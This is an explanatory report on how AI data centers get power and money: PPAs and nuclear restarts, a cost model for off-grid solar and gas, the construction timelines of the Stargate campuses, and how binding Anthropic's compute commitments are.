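The contract is a *power purchase agreement* (PPA). The buyer promises to pay an agreed price for a plant's output over many years, and that promise helps the seller finance the plant. The electricity usually flows into the grid, not down a private wire. In a purely financial PPA, the seller sells its electricity on the open market, and the two sides settle the difference between the agreed price *K* and the market price *P* on each of *Q* megawatt-hours:

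payment from buyer to seller = (*K* − *P*) × *Q*

Suppose *K* is $90 per megawatt-hour. If the market price falls to $50, the buyer pays the seller $40. If it rises to $110, the seller pays the buyer $20. The seller receives $90 either way. The buyer normally owes nothing until the plant runs, so the seller carries most of the construction risk. A PPA does not shorten the buyer's wait for its own grid connection.

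To restart Crane, Constellation has to inspect and repair the plant, satisfy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and recover the right to send power into the grid. In June 2026 federal regulators let it transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Constellation aims to produce electricity before the end of 2027, which would be about three years after the contract. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts restart-related projects at about $1.6 billion. Neither Constellation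 nor Microsoft has published the electricity price or what Microsoft would owe for leaving early.

Few other shut-down reactors can be restarted. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, describes three restarts that use the same federal approach, and Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts their combined capacity at 2.25 GW. Owners can also increase the output of reactors that already run. Sonal Patel's *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (2026) reports that Google signed a 20-year PPA in October 2026 to support 890 MW of upgrades at 11 Constellation reactors. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 billion per GW, which is roughly a tenth to a seventh of the cost that Bernstein's estimates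 imply for a GW of data center.

Restarting or upgrading a reactor adds electricity, but a contract with a reactor already running at full output only changes who pays for its power. Any new data center on the grid still needs power from somewhere else. Constellation now offers contracts that combine existing reactors with new batteries, new generation and payments to customers who cut their use at busy times (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*).

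New reactors will come too late for data centers planned for this decade. The two most recent in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than ten years to build. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier predictions that small modular reactors, which are built largely in factories, will also come too late to meet near-term demand from AI.

### What it costs to start sooner

Solar panels with batteries need neither a turbine nor a utility's permission to connect. A developer takes about 24 months to buy land and equipment, obtain permits and build, and pays nearly all the cost at the start. Newkirk and colleagues asked whether this speed is worth the price.

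The study modeled four power systems at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: solar and batteries on alternating current, solar and batteries on direct current, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and an ordinary grid connection. Each system had to power the same chips, and the off-grid systems had to supply full power in at least 99 percent of hours. The main case is a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts.

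Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), but the grid runs on alternating current (AC). A conventional solar site converts its power to AC and then back to DC for the chips. An all-DC site skips those steps, so it loses less energy and needs fewer panels and batteries. The average saving is 18 percent. In West Texas, the DC system delivers electricity at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.33 for the AC version.

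On the cost of energy alone, the grid usually wins. The paper therefore adds the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits. For each year *t*, this lost value is

*VLC<sub>t</sub>* = number of chips × idle hours × $2.40,

where $2.40 is the hourly rent for an H100. The *speed-adjusted cost of energy* is then

LCOE<sub>adj</sub> = [Σ (*C<sub>t</sub>* + *O<sub>t</sub>* + *VLC<sub>t</sub>*) / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*+0.5</sup>] ÷ [Σ *E<sub>t</sub>* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*+0.5</sup>].

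*C* is the capital cost, *O* the operating cost and *E* the energy delivered. The discount rate *r*, set at 7 percent, gives less weight to later years. The result is a price per kilowatt-hour that includes the cost of waiting.

If a hundred thousand chips sit idle waiting for power, they lose about $2.1 billion in rent a year. Running them would use roughly $215 million of electricity a year at the West Texas solar price, excluding cooling, which is about a tenth of the lost rent.

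With this cost included, and if a gas plant takes four years, DC solar is the cheapest of the four systems in 85 percent of locations, and the grid is cheapest in nearly all the rest. If a gas plant takes three years, DC solar is cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. Gas does best in cloudier regions such as the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

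The paper's figures also give a rough estimate of the extra cost of getting power sooner in Texas. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs the West Texas site about $92 million over its life. Grid power in Houston costs $0.055 per kilowatt-hour, so choosing solar at $0.27 adds about $2 billion, close to a year's rent on the chips. The faster system is worth buying if it brings power more than about a year sooner. In the model's East Texas case, the grid takes three years and solar takes two, and the grid is slightly the better choice.

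The 85 percent figure depends heavily on how the paper values idle chips. It counts their full rent as lost from the first day, as though the company had already bought them and had nowhere else to put them. A company that expects a delay will order the chips later or install them at another site, so it loses only the profit it would have made. In the median location, the grid becomes cheaper than DC solar once an hour on a chip is worth less than $1.61, about a third below the paper's assumption. As long as chips remain scarcer than powered buildings, a site that opens early mostly takes chips from other sites.

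Other assumptions favor the grid or gas. The paper leaves out the cost of upgrading the grid for a new data center, and it estimates the wait for a grid connection from power plants' applications because there are no better data on large users. It also assumes that a turbine arrives in three years, although GE Vernova is now booking turbine slots for 2031. The 55 percent result is therefore most relevant to a company that already has an early delivery slot.

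Some of the DC safety equipment for solar sites is not yet on the market, and nobody has shown that a complete system works at more than 100 megawatts. A site needs hundreds or thousands of acres, and the cost of its power depends more on the longest cloudy spell than on total sunshine. The modeled cost is $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at a place in Colorado and $0.61 at one in northern California with the same annual sunlight. Gas plants also get cheaper per unit as they get larger, while solar barely does, so gas may be somewhat more competitive for a gigawatt campus than for the 131-megawatt site in the main case.

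Even with these reservations, the paper makes a good case that a developer facing a five-year grid queue can start sooner if it pays more for electricity, accepts occasional interruptions or moves to a sunnier place. Whether this increases the world's total compute depends on what the money buys. Outbidding another customer for a turbine slot delays that customer's turbine. Solar panels and batteries add supply without using a turbine, as long as the factories that make them can keep up.

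### Why the power supply outlasts the chips

Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels last 25 years and that the owner replaces the batteries once, after year 13. If an operator replaced its chips every five years, one set of panels would power five generations of chips. Gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. The Crane nuclear plant first produced commercial power in 1974 and would be 53 years old when it restarts.

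A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Turbines and solar panels don't face the same competition, since a new chip runs equally well on electricity from an old plant or a new one. Where power is scarce, operators have a reason to retire working chips early, because each old chip uses electricity that a better one could use. A long-lived power supply therefore limits a site's electricity for decades, but the site's computing can still grow as operators replace its chips.

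It does much more to settle where the computing happens and what energy it uses. A turbine that arrives in 2031 could still be burning gas in the 2060s. An off-grid plant also has only one customer, so if the data center closes, the owner must find another tenant, build a line to the grid, or dismantle and sell the equipment. The model's batteries would still have 89 percent of their original health at year 13, so the owner would be able to sell some of that equipment. A plant on the grid can sell to anyone, and its contracts are less tied to a place. Microsoft could close a data center in Pennsylvania and open one in another state while still paying for Crane's electricity.

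## Building the Stargate campuses

In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a new company that would spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Almost two years later, Stargate campuses are under construction in five states, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, is known to be running. Crews had started clearing the land there nearly eight months before the announcement.

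### Who owns, pays for and uses each part

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* names OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX as the initial investors. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The partners promised to start spending $100 billion immediately, and Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would borrow part of it from outside lenders. The first site was probably one that Oracle was already leasing from the builder Crusoe in Abilene, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project*.

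In practice, Stargate is a label for several separate deals rather than a single joint company, and different companies carry the risk at each site. When the partners announced five more sites in September 2025, SoftBank (2025) described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that OpenAI and Oracle are apparently developing their sites outside the joint company, without SoftBank.

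At Abilene, Crusoe puts up the buildings and the gas plant and leases the buildings to Oracle, which owns the chips. In the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note that Oracle has paid for its data centers mainly with debt, while most of the big cloud companies use their profits.

Oracle will also own the chips at the next two large campuses. Vantage Data Centers is building one of them, Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the other, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where Oracle has signed an 18-year lease, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*. SoftBank plans to own the hardware at two smaller sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio.

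In September 2025 the partners put their planned capacity at nearly 7 GW and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year, meaning they would have signed up the sites and partners for it. The week they gave these figures, the first building at Abilene was just reaching full operation, with 103 MW for its computing equipment.

### Abilene, building by building

Land clearing at Abilene began at the end of May 2024. That summer, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant, and Texas approved it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The walls of the first two buildings started going up in September. Crusoe ordered ten GE Vernova turbines in December and another 19 the following June. Because these were aeroderivative turbines, Crusoe avoided the queue for large ones.

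Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, while crews were still finishing the first building. That building was fully working by late September, which Epoch AI estimates was 16 months after land clearing. Other counts differ depending on when they start and end. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of work on the walls and calls it the fastest build it has measured. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 13 months, which would fit a count that ends when the first racks arrived.

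Construction at Abilene was fast partly because the site already had a 200-megawatt grid substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. Epoch AI considers the substation large enough to power the first two buildings. Only five of the first ten gas turbines were in place when the first building reached full operation. Abilene's speed is therefore weak evidence that a developer can build quickly by generating its own power.

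Later buildings took longer than planned. Crusoe meant to finish the third and fourth in March 2026. They looked complete in satellite images that month, and in April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted them as running. A few days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which matches the capacity of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI then moved its estimated start date to late May, and Cleanview, citing Crusoe, found them still offline in June. Satellite images show chillers and parked cars, but not whether the machines inside work.

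Oracle confirmed on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts. It reasons that the eighth building looked in March much as the third had the previous September, and that the third was running seven months later. But Epoch AI's own timeline says the third building started in late May, eight months later, which would move the estimate to late November. Full operation by December is likely, but neither Oracle nor OpenAI has confirmed it.

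The eight buildings need about 1.2 GW, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI had forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW by this measure in July 2026. Abilene needed a seventh building to pass that level, so it was about four months late.

Problems with power and cooling equipment also took finished buildings at Abilene offline for days at a time during the first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its buildings and gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips. A typical building with a grid connection costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the grid, because a grid customer pays for power plants through its electricity bills rather than upfront.

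OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft then took it over. The decision came soon after the winter failures, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

### Frontier and its 620 engines

Stargate Frontier is about 20 kilometers from Abilene. Vantage plans ten buildings there, with about 2 GW of power in total, including 1.4 GW for computing equipment. It cleared the land in August 2025, started the first building's steel frame around January 2026 and was adding the roof by April.

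Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a state construction filing gives February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment, and projects that the first building will be running in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Opening later gives Frontier a newer generation of Nvidia chips than Abilene's, which makes up for part of the delay. With these chips, Frontier should have about 3.6 times Abilene's computing capacity on 1.7 times the power once the tenth building is running.

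The campus will make its own electricity with gas engines. The power company VoltaGrid first obtained a permit for 210 engines totaling 709 megawatts, enough for about three of the ten buildings. On November 19, 2026, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 megawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). That is nearly 30 percent more than the campus should need, presumably because an off-grid plant needs spare engines to cover repairs and breakdowns.

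Vantage ordered the engines before it had the larger permit. Cleanview reported in June that the company had ordered more than 670 of them, with the same total capacity. If Texas had refused the permit, Vantage would have had to find a grid connection, sell many of the engines, or finish a much smaller campus.

Texas had just ended a two-month pause in approving such permits, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on halting data center permits until new safeguards were in place. On the day the permit was issued, Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, said a governor can't stop data centers that already have permits. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources similarly expected an earlier moratorium on new approvals to have little effect on projects already under construction.

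### New Mexico's missing gas

The developers of Project Jupiter in New Mexico started building in the fall of 2025, before they had a way to bring in gas or permission to use it. They originally planned to burn gas in turbines, use diesel generators as well, and supply the gas through a new 17-mile pipeline.

In March 2026 the State Land Office refused permits for the pipeline, which would cross state land. Oracle then replaced the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle's *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026) presents the change as a response to the community and a clearer way to comply with state energy law. SemiAnalysis describes it as an emergency move forced by permitting delays. Both accounts could be true. Oracle estimates that the fuel cells will cut emissions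 by about 92 percent, according to ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter*, but they still need the pipeline.

The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again in July, citing emissions and the burden on the state's water. In August the pipeline company delayed the opening from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Oracle had raised its fuel-cell order to 2.8 GW.

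The campus also needs an air-quality permit. Source NM's *NM environment officials will hold public hearing* reports that the state originally had until April 22 to decide, but chose to hold a hearing after receiving more than 7,000 public comments. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, cited the pipeline in arguing that the September hearing was premature, and the state's Supreme Court paused it in August. At the start of September, the court refused the developers' request to restart part of the process, according to the public radio station KANW (2026). Later that month, it rejected two challenges and let permitting resume, as KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports.

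In early November, the state and the developers of Project Jupiter asked to postpone the public hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). It was the developers' first request for more time. The finished buildings still had no power at the time.

The New Mexico campus has the least reliable schedule of the three large campuses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimates that it will be complete at the end of 2028, with 1,750 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI added a year to the end date in a stormwater permit, so the estimate reflects the pace of construction more than the supply of gas. SemiAnalysis thinks gas problems could delay the project by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

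### Promised, signed, rising and running

The table gives the latest known position at each site. Capacities are for the whole site, including cooling, except at the last one.

| Site | Announced | Contracts and permits | Construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle lease from Crusoe | Began mid-2024; last two buildings probably finished | About 0.9 GW in September 2026; an estimated 1.2 GW since November |
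| Frontier, Texas | 2.0 GW | Engines ordered; full air permit since November 2026 | Began August 2025 | None |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 18-year Oracle lease; fuel cells ordered; no air permit | Began fall 2025; some buildings finished | None |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy to build and operate | Began mid-2025; first building due by October 2026 | None in April 2026 |
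| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage to build | Foundations in early 2026 | None in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | DTE Energy to supply all power | Foundations in March 2026 | None in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank venture with Foxconn | Some land cleared | None in April 2026 |
| Former uranium plant, Ohio | 10 GW of power supply | 20-year OpenAI lease | Due to run through 2032 | None; first 800 MW due in 2028 |

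The first seven sites add up to about 9.6 GW, close to the 10 GW the partners promised. About an eighth of that capacity is running if all of Abilene is operating. Work has started at all seven sites, and Epoch AI judged in April that enough time remained to finish by 2029. It also warned about financing, equipment and local opposition. Lordstown, for example, has banned further data centers.

Announced dollar amounts are harder to compare than gigawatts. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports the June groundbreaking in Michigan, where satellite images had shown foundation work three months earlier. At 1.4 GW, $16 billion is about $11 billion per gigawatt, the usual price of a building without chips, so the figure probably excludes them. In New Mexico, the developers have spoken of investing up to $165 billion, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate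 of $66.3 billion. They may be counting several generations of chips.

The largest addition came in August 2026, when OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building on the site of a former uranium plant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports plans for a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The 10-gigawatt figure refers to the new energy infrastructure, so the computing equipment will get less power than that. Only 800 megawatts of computing capacity is scheduled, for 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. The lease roughly doubles OpenAI's planned capacity on paper but will add little before the end of the decade.

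### How long other builders take

Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 23 large American AI data centers from Epoch AI's database and excluded three that had no start date. For the rest, they counted the months from announcement or land clearing to the first working phase, though some of the end dates were forecasts. Sites that rely mainly on their own power plants averaged 13 months, and sites that rely on the grid averaged 25. For a new project, the researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have lengthened and the database may favor unusually fast projects.

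| Project | Main power | To first working phase | To full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | On-site | 13 months | Not measured |
| US average | Grid | 25 months | Not measured |
| Abilene | Grid and on-site gas | 16 months | 29 months (estimate) |
| Frontier | On-site gas engines | 24 months (forecast) | 39 months (forecast) |
| Project Jupiter | On-site fuel cells | Unknown | 39 months (forecast) |
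| Colossus 1 | Mobile gas generators | 4 months | Not measured |

Frontier's first building should take nearly twice as long as the average for sites with their own power, though that average mixes small first phases with large ones. Neither it nor the 25-month average for grid-powered sites measures how long a whole campus takes, because a developer can open a few halls long before finishing the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that even a 100-megawatt data center takes another year to fill after it first starts up.

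Colossus 1 in Memphis is the extreme case. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says it built the site and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days. Abilene's first building, with the equivalent of 127,000 such chips, took about four times as long. But xAI started with an empty factory, so it didn't have to construct a building. It also used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the project as unrepresentative for that reason. Other developers could also save months if they found a suitable building, but an old factory is too small for a gigawatt campus, and running turbines without a permit risks legal trouble.

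Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe started in Abilene, and chose grid power. According to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much running. On-site power may speed up the first building, but the campus on grid power reached a gigawatt first. Abilene has since overtaken New Carlisle in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, it has about 25 percent more because it uses faster chips, even though it has only 824 MW for computing equipment, compared with 1,037 MW at New Carlisle.

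### When stopping becomes expensive

Most of the spending comes late, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost and usually arrive at the end of construction. Epoch AI puts Frontier's full cost at $53 billion. If computing equipment is 70 percent of that, about $37 billion will pay for machines that Oracle won't need to install until 2027 and 2028.

If the partners had abandoned Frontier in early December 2026, they would have lost much of what they had spent on land, unfinished buildings and engines, which was some part of the remaining $16 billion, though they could have sold the engines. They would have avoided most of the $37 billion unless Oracle had already signed chip orders that it couldn't cancel. From mid-2027, the cost of stopping will rise in ten steps, by about $5.3 billion as each building is finished. The partners could still decide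 to equip only some of the buildings.

Pausing a project costs less than abandoning it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay cuts the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center by $543 million, or a little over 5 percent. That is about a third of the loss implied by Newkirk and colleagues' figure for idle chips, because in the Carnegie model the owner of a late building also buys its chips later. If the loss is proportional to capacity, a year's pause at the 1.4 GW Frontier campus would cost around $7.6 billion. This estimate depends heavily on future chip rents, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider very uncertain.

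Companies sometimes pause or leave campus projects partway through. In June 2026, Crusoe paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at its customer's request (ServerNews, *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion before anyone had installed chips there, and Microsoft wanted the site.

Leaving later will be harder, partly because other companies now demand protection. At the Ohio campus, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised in November to protect other electricity customers if its projects fall through. These guarantees put more of the cost of a cancelled campus on the companies that backed it.

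Governments face a different deadline, which depends on permits. New Mexico can still keep Project Jupiter from operating by withholding a permit, even though some of the project's buildings are finished. In Texas, the incoming governor has said it is too late to stop projects that already have permits. Frontier got its full permit in November 2026, before most of the money for its chips is due and about nine months before its first building should start operating.

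## What compute contracts bind and what can be cancelled

How much a company loses by abandoning a data center depends on what it has signed and how much of the site has been built. News reports often give dollar totals for announcements, orders and leases alike, although some of these commit a buyer to 20 years of payments and others are not binding. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave an unusually detailed account of its obligations when it prepared to go public in the fall of 2026.

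### From press release to secured loan

The forms below run from the softest to the firmest, judged by what the buyer would still owe if it changed its mind.

| Form | What the buyer owes | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | Nothing | Change the plan |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing beyond further talks | Stop negotiating |
| Conditional order | The price, once certain conditions hold | None of its own, but the order lapses if the conditions fail |
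| Cancellable contract | Payments until the notice period ends | Give notice |
| Take-or-pay contract | A minimum, whether or not it uses the service | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Non-cancellable lease | Rent for the whole term | None short of default |
| Debt secured on the asset | The loan and its interest | Repay, or default and lose the asset |

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in which Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the two companies might never sign a final contract.

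A conditional order often depends on something the buyer doesn't control. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, will lapse if Lambda can't lease a building, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Under a take-or-pay contract with a minimum *M*, a buyer that uses services worth *U* pays

payment = max(*M*, *U*).

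Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum sum even if it uses less. Anthropic's contract with Google has a minimum of $121.3 billion, so if Anthropic used only $80 billion of services, it would still owe Google another $41.3 billion. A non-cancellable lease instead commits the tenant to keep paying for particular machines or a particular building, even if better ones become available.

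With a secured loan, the money has already gone into the asset. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips or the building and find another user. CoreWeave, another chip-rental company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A loan like this binds the owner firmly but does little to determine who will use the equipment.

Like gas turbine reservations, many of the largest compute contracts are firm in some parts and soft in others.

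### Anthropic's $900 billion

In its amended filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $447.5 billion of this is due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. On November 10, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion and the part due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In both versions, about half of the total is due after 2030.

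About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is softer. It belongs to agreements that a party has the right to terminate, or that begin only if certain conditions hold, such as the supplier finding finance, a site or a permit. The rest is hard:

hard share = (895.4 − 213.8) / 895.4 = 681.6 / 895.4 ≈ 76 percent.

The hard share is still about 76 percent of the November 10 total, whether the extra $5.5 billion is hard or soft. That total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to spend under agreements with no fixed value. Counting that spending as soft commitments would lower the hard share to about 64 percent.

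The amount of hard payments due before 2031 is less clear. Of the conditional money, $4.3 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and the other $209.5 billion falls due later. Anthropic's hard payments through the end of 2030 would be about $234 billion if all of that later money came due by then, and about $443 billion if none of it did.

Other counts put the binding share of Anthropic's commitments between two-thirds and four-fifths. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the filing in September, and its story, which KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, put the share at about 80 percent of $518 billion. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and leases on equipment from the chip designer Broadcom make up $413.7 billion of that total. The remaining fifth, which is less binding, consists of agreements with SpaceXAI and the chipmaker AMD. AIStockWire's *OpenAI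 and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor site's tally of compute contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion, or 66 percent, as non-cancellable. It leaves out data center leases and counts some contracts at their upper limits. The counts differ mostly because they include different agreements.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
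|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Same as above, or part by part for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion in the September draft | Not given in the draft | Only in a default |
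| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that this comes to about $34 billion a year if each minimum is spread evenly over its contract. Anthropic can't reduce these payments by using less compute. But the cloud companies must still deliver the capacity, and Microsoft told investors in October that some chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

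Much of the uncertainty in the other contracts comes from the suppliers. Nscale, another data center company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and the AMD agreement depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms. In late October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. His claim is weak evidence because he owns a competitor of these companies. But if he is even partly right, lenders could reduce Anthropic's future compute by declining to finance its suppliers, even if Anthropic cancels nothing.

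Suppliers also lend to their customer. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent on chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9 percent, $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. Anthropic gets more time to pay, but the notes don't make the lease any easier to leave.

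Anthropic can afford the next year of payments. It had $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. Later payments depend on revenue from customers, who have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That should protect it from an ordinary slowdown, but less so if its forecast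 is too optimistic.

### Ninety days' notice

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, are much easier to end. They cover Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the combined yearly average of the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums.

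One agreement is firm until January 2027 and the other until March. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could end the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Even at the full rate from October 2026, the agreements would cost only about $25 billion by then, a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion apparently includes only these firm months. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion to longer-term commitments. The remaining $24 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI if it gave notice as early as possible. If the total does include only the firm months, it leaves out most of the $120.5 billion, and adding the two figures would double-count those months.

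SpaceXAI can also end the contract. In May 2026 Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on each side, and wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, the price was $1.25 billion a month and either side could give notice from about August. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and shows that by October they had more than doubled the monthly price and moved the earliest notice to January. Anthropic could still lose the capacity in spring 2027 if SpaceXAI wanted it for its own models or found a customer willing to pay more.

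Replacements may not be ready by then. Nearly all the payments under Anthropic's conditional agreements fall after September 2027, which suggests most of that capacity will arrive after that date too. Other long-term supply will grow in the meantime, so the gap would be smaller than the conditional figures alone imply.

### The price of deciding late

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable supply under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

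Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium, but its accounts allow a rough guess. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute was about $2.08 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, when revenue was $16.96 billion and compute cost $9.86 billion. At the second-quarter ratio, the same revenue would have required only $8.16 billion of compute, $1.7 billion less. If the whole difference came from the premium, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute that would usually have cost about $3.3 billion, or roughly 50 percent extra.

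That figure could easily be wrong in either direction. Anthropic says it became more efficient during the quarter, which would hide part of the premium. But compute bought for research, or ahead of expected demand, lowers revenue per dollar just as a high price does. The second quarter probably also included some short-term compute, because the SpaceX deals began in May.

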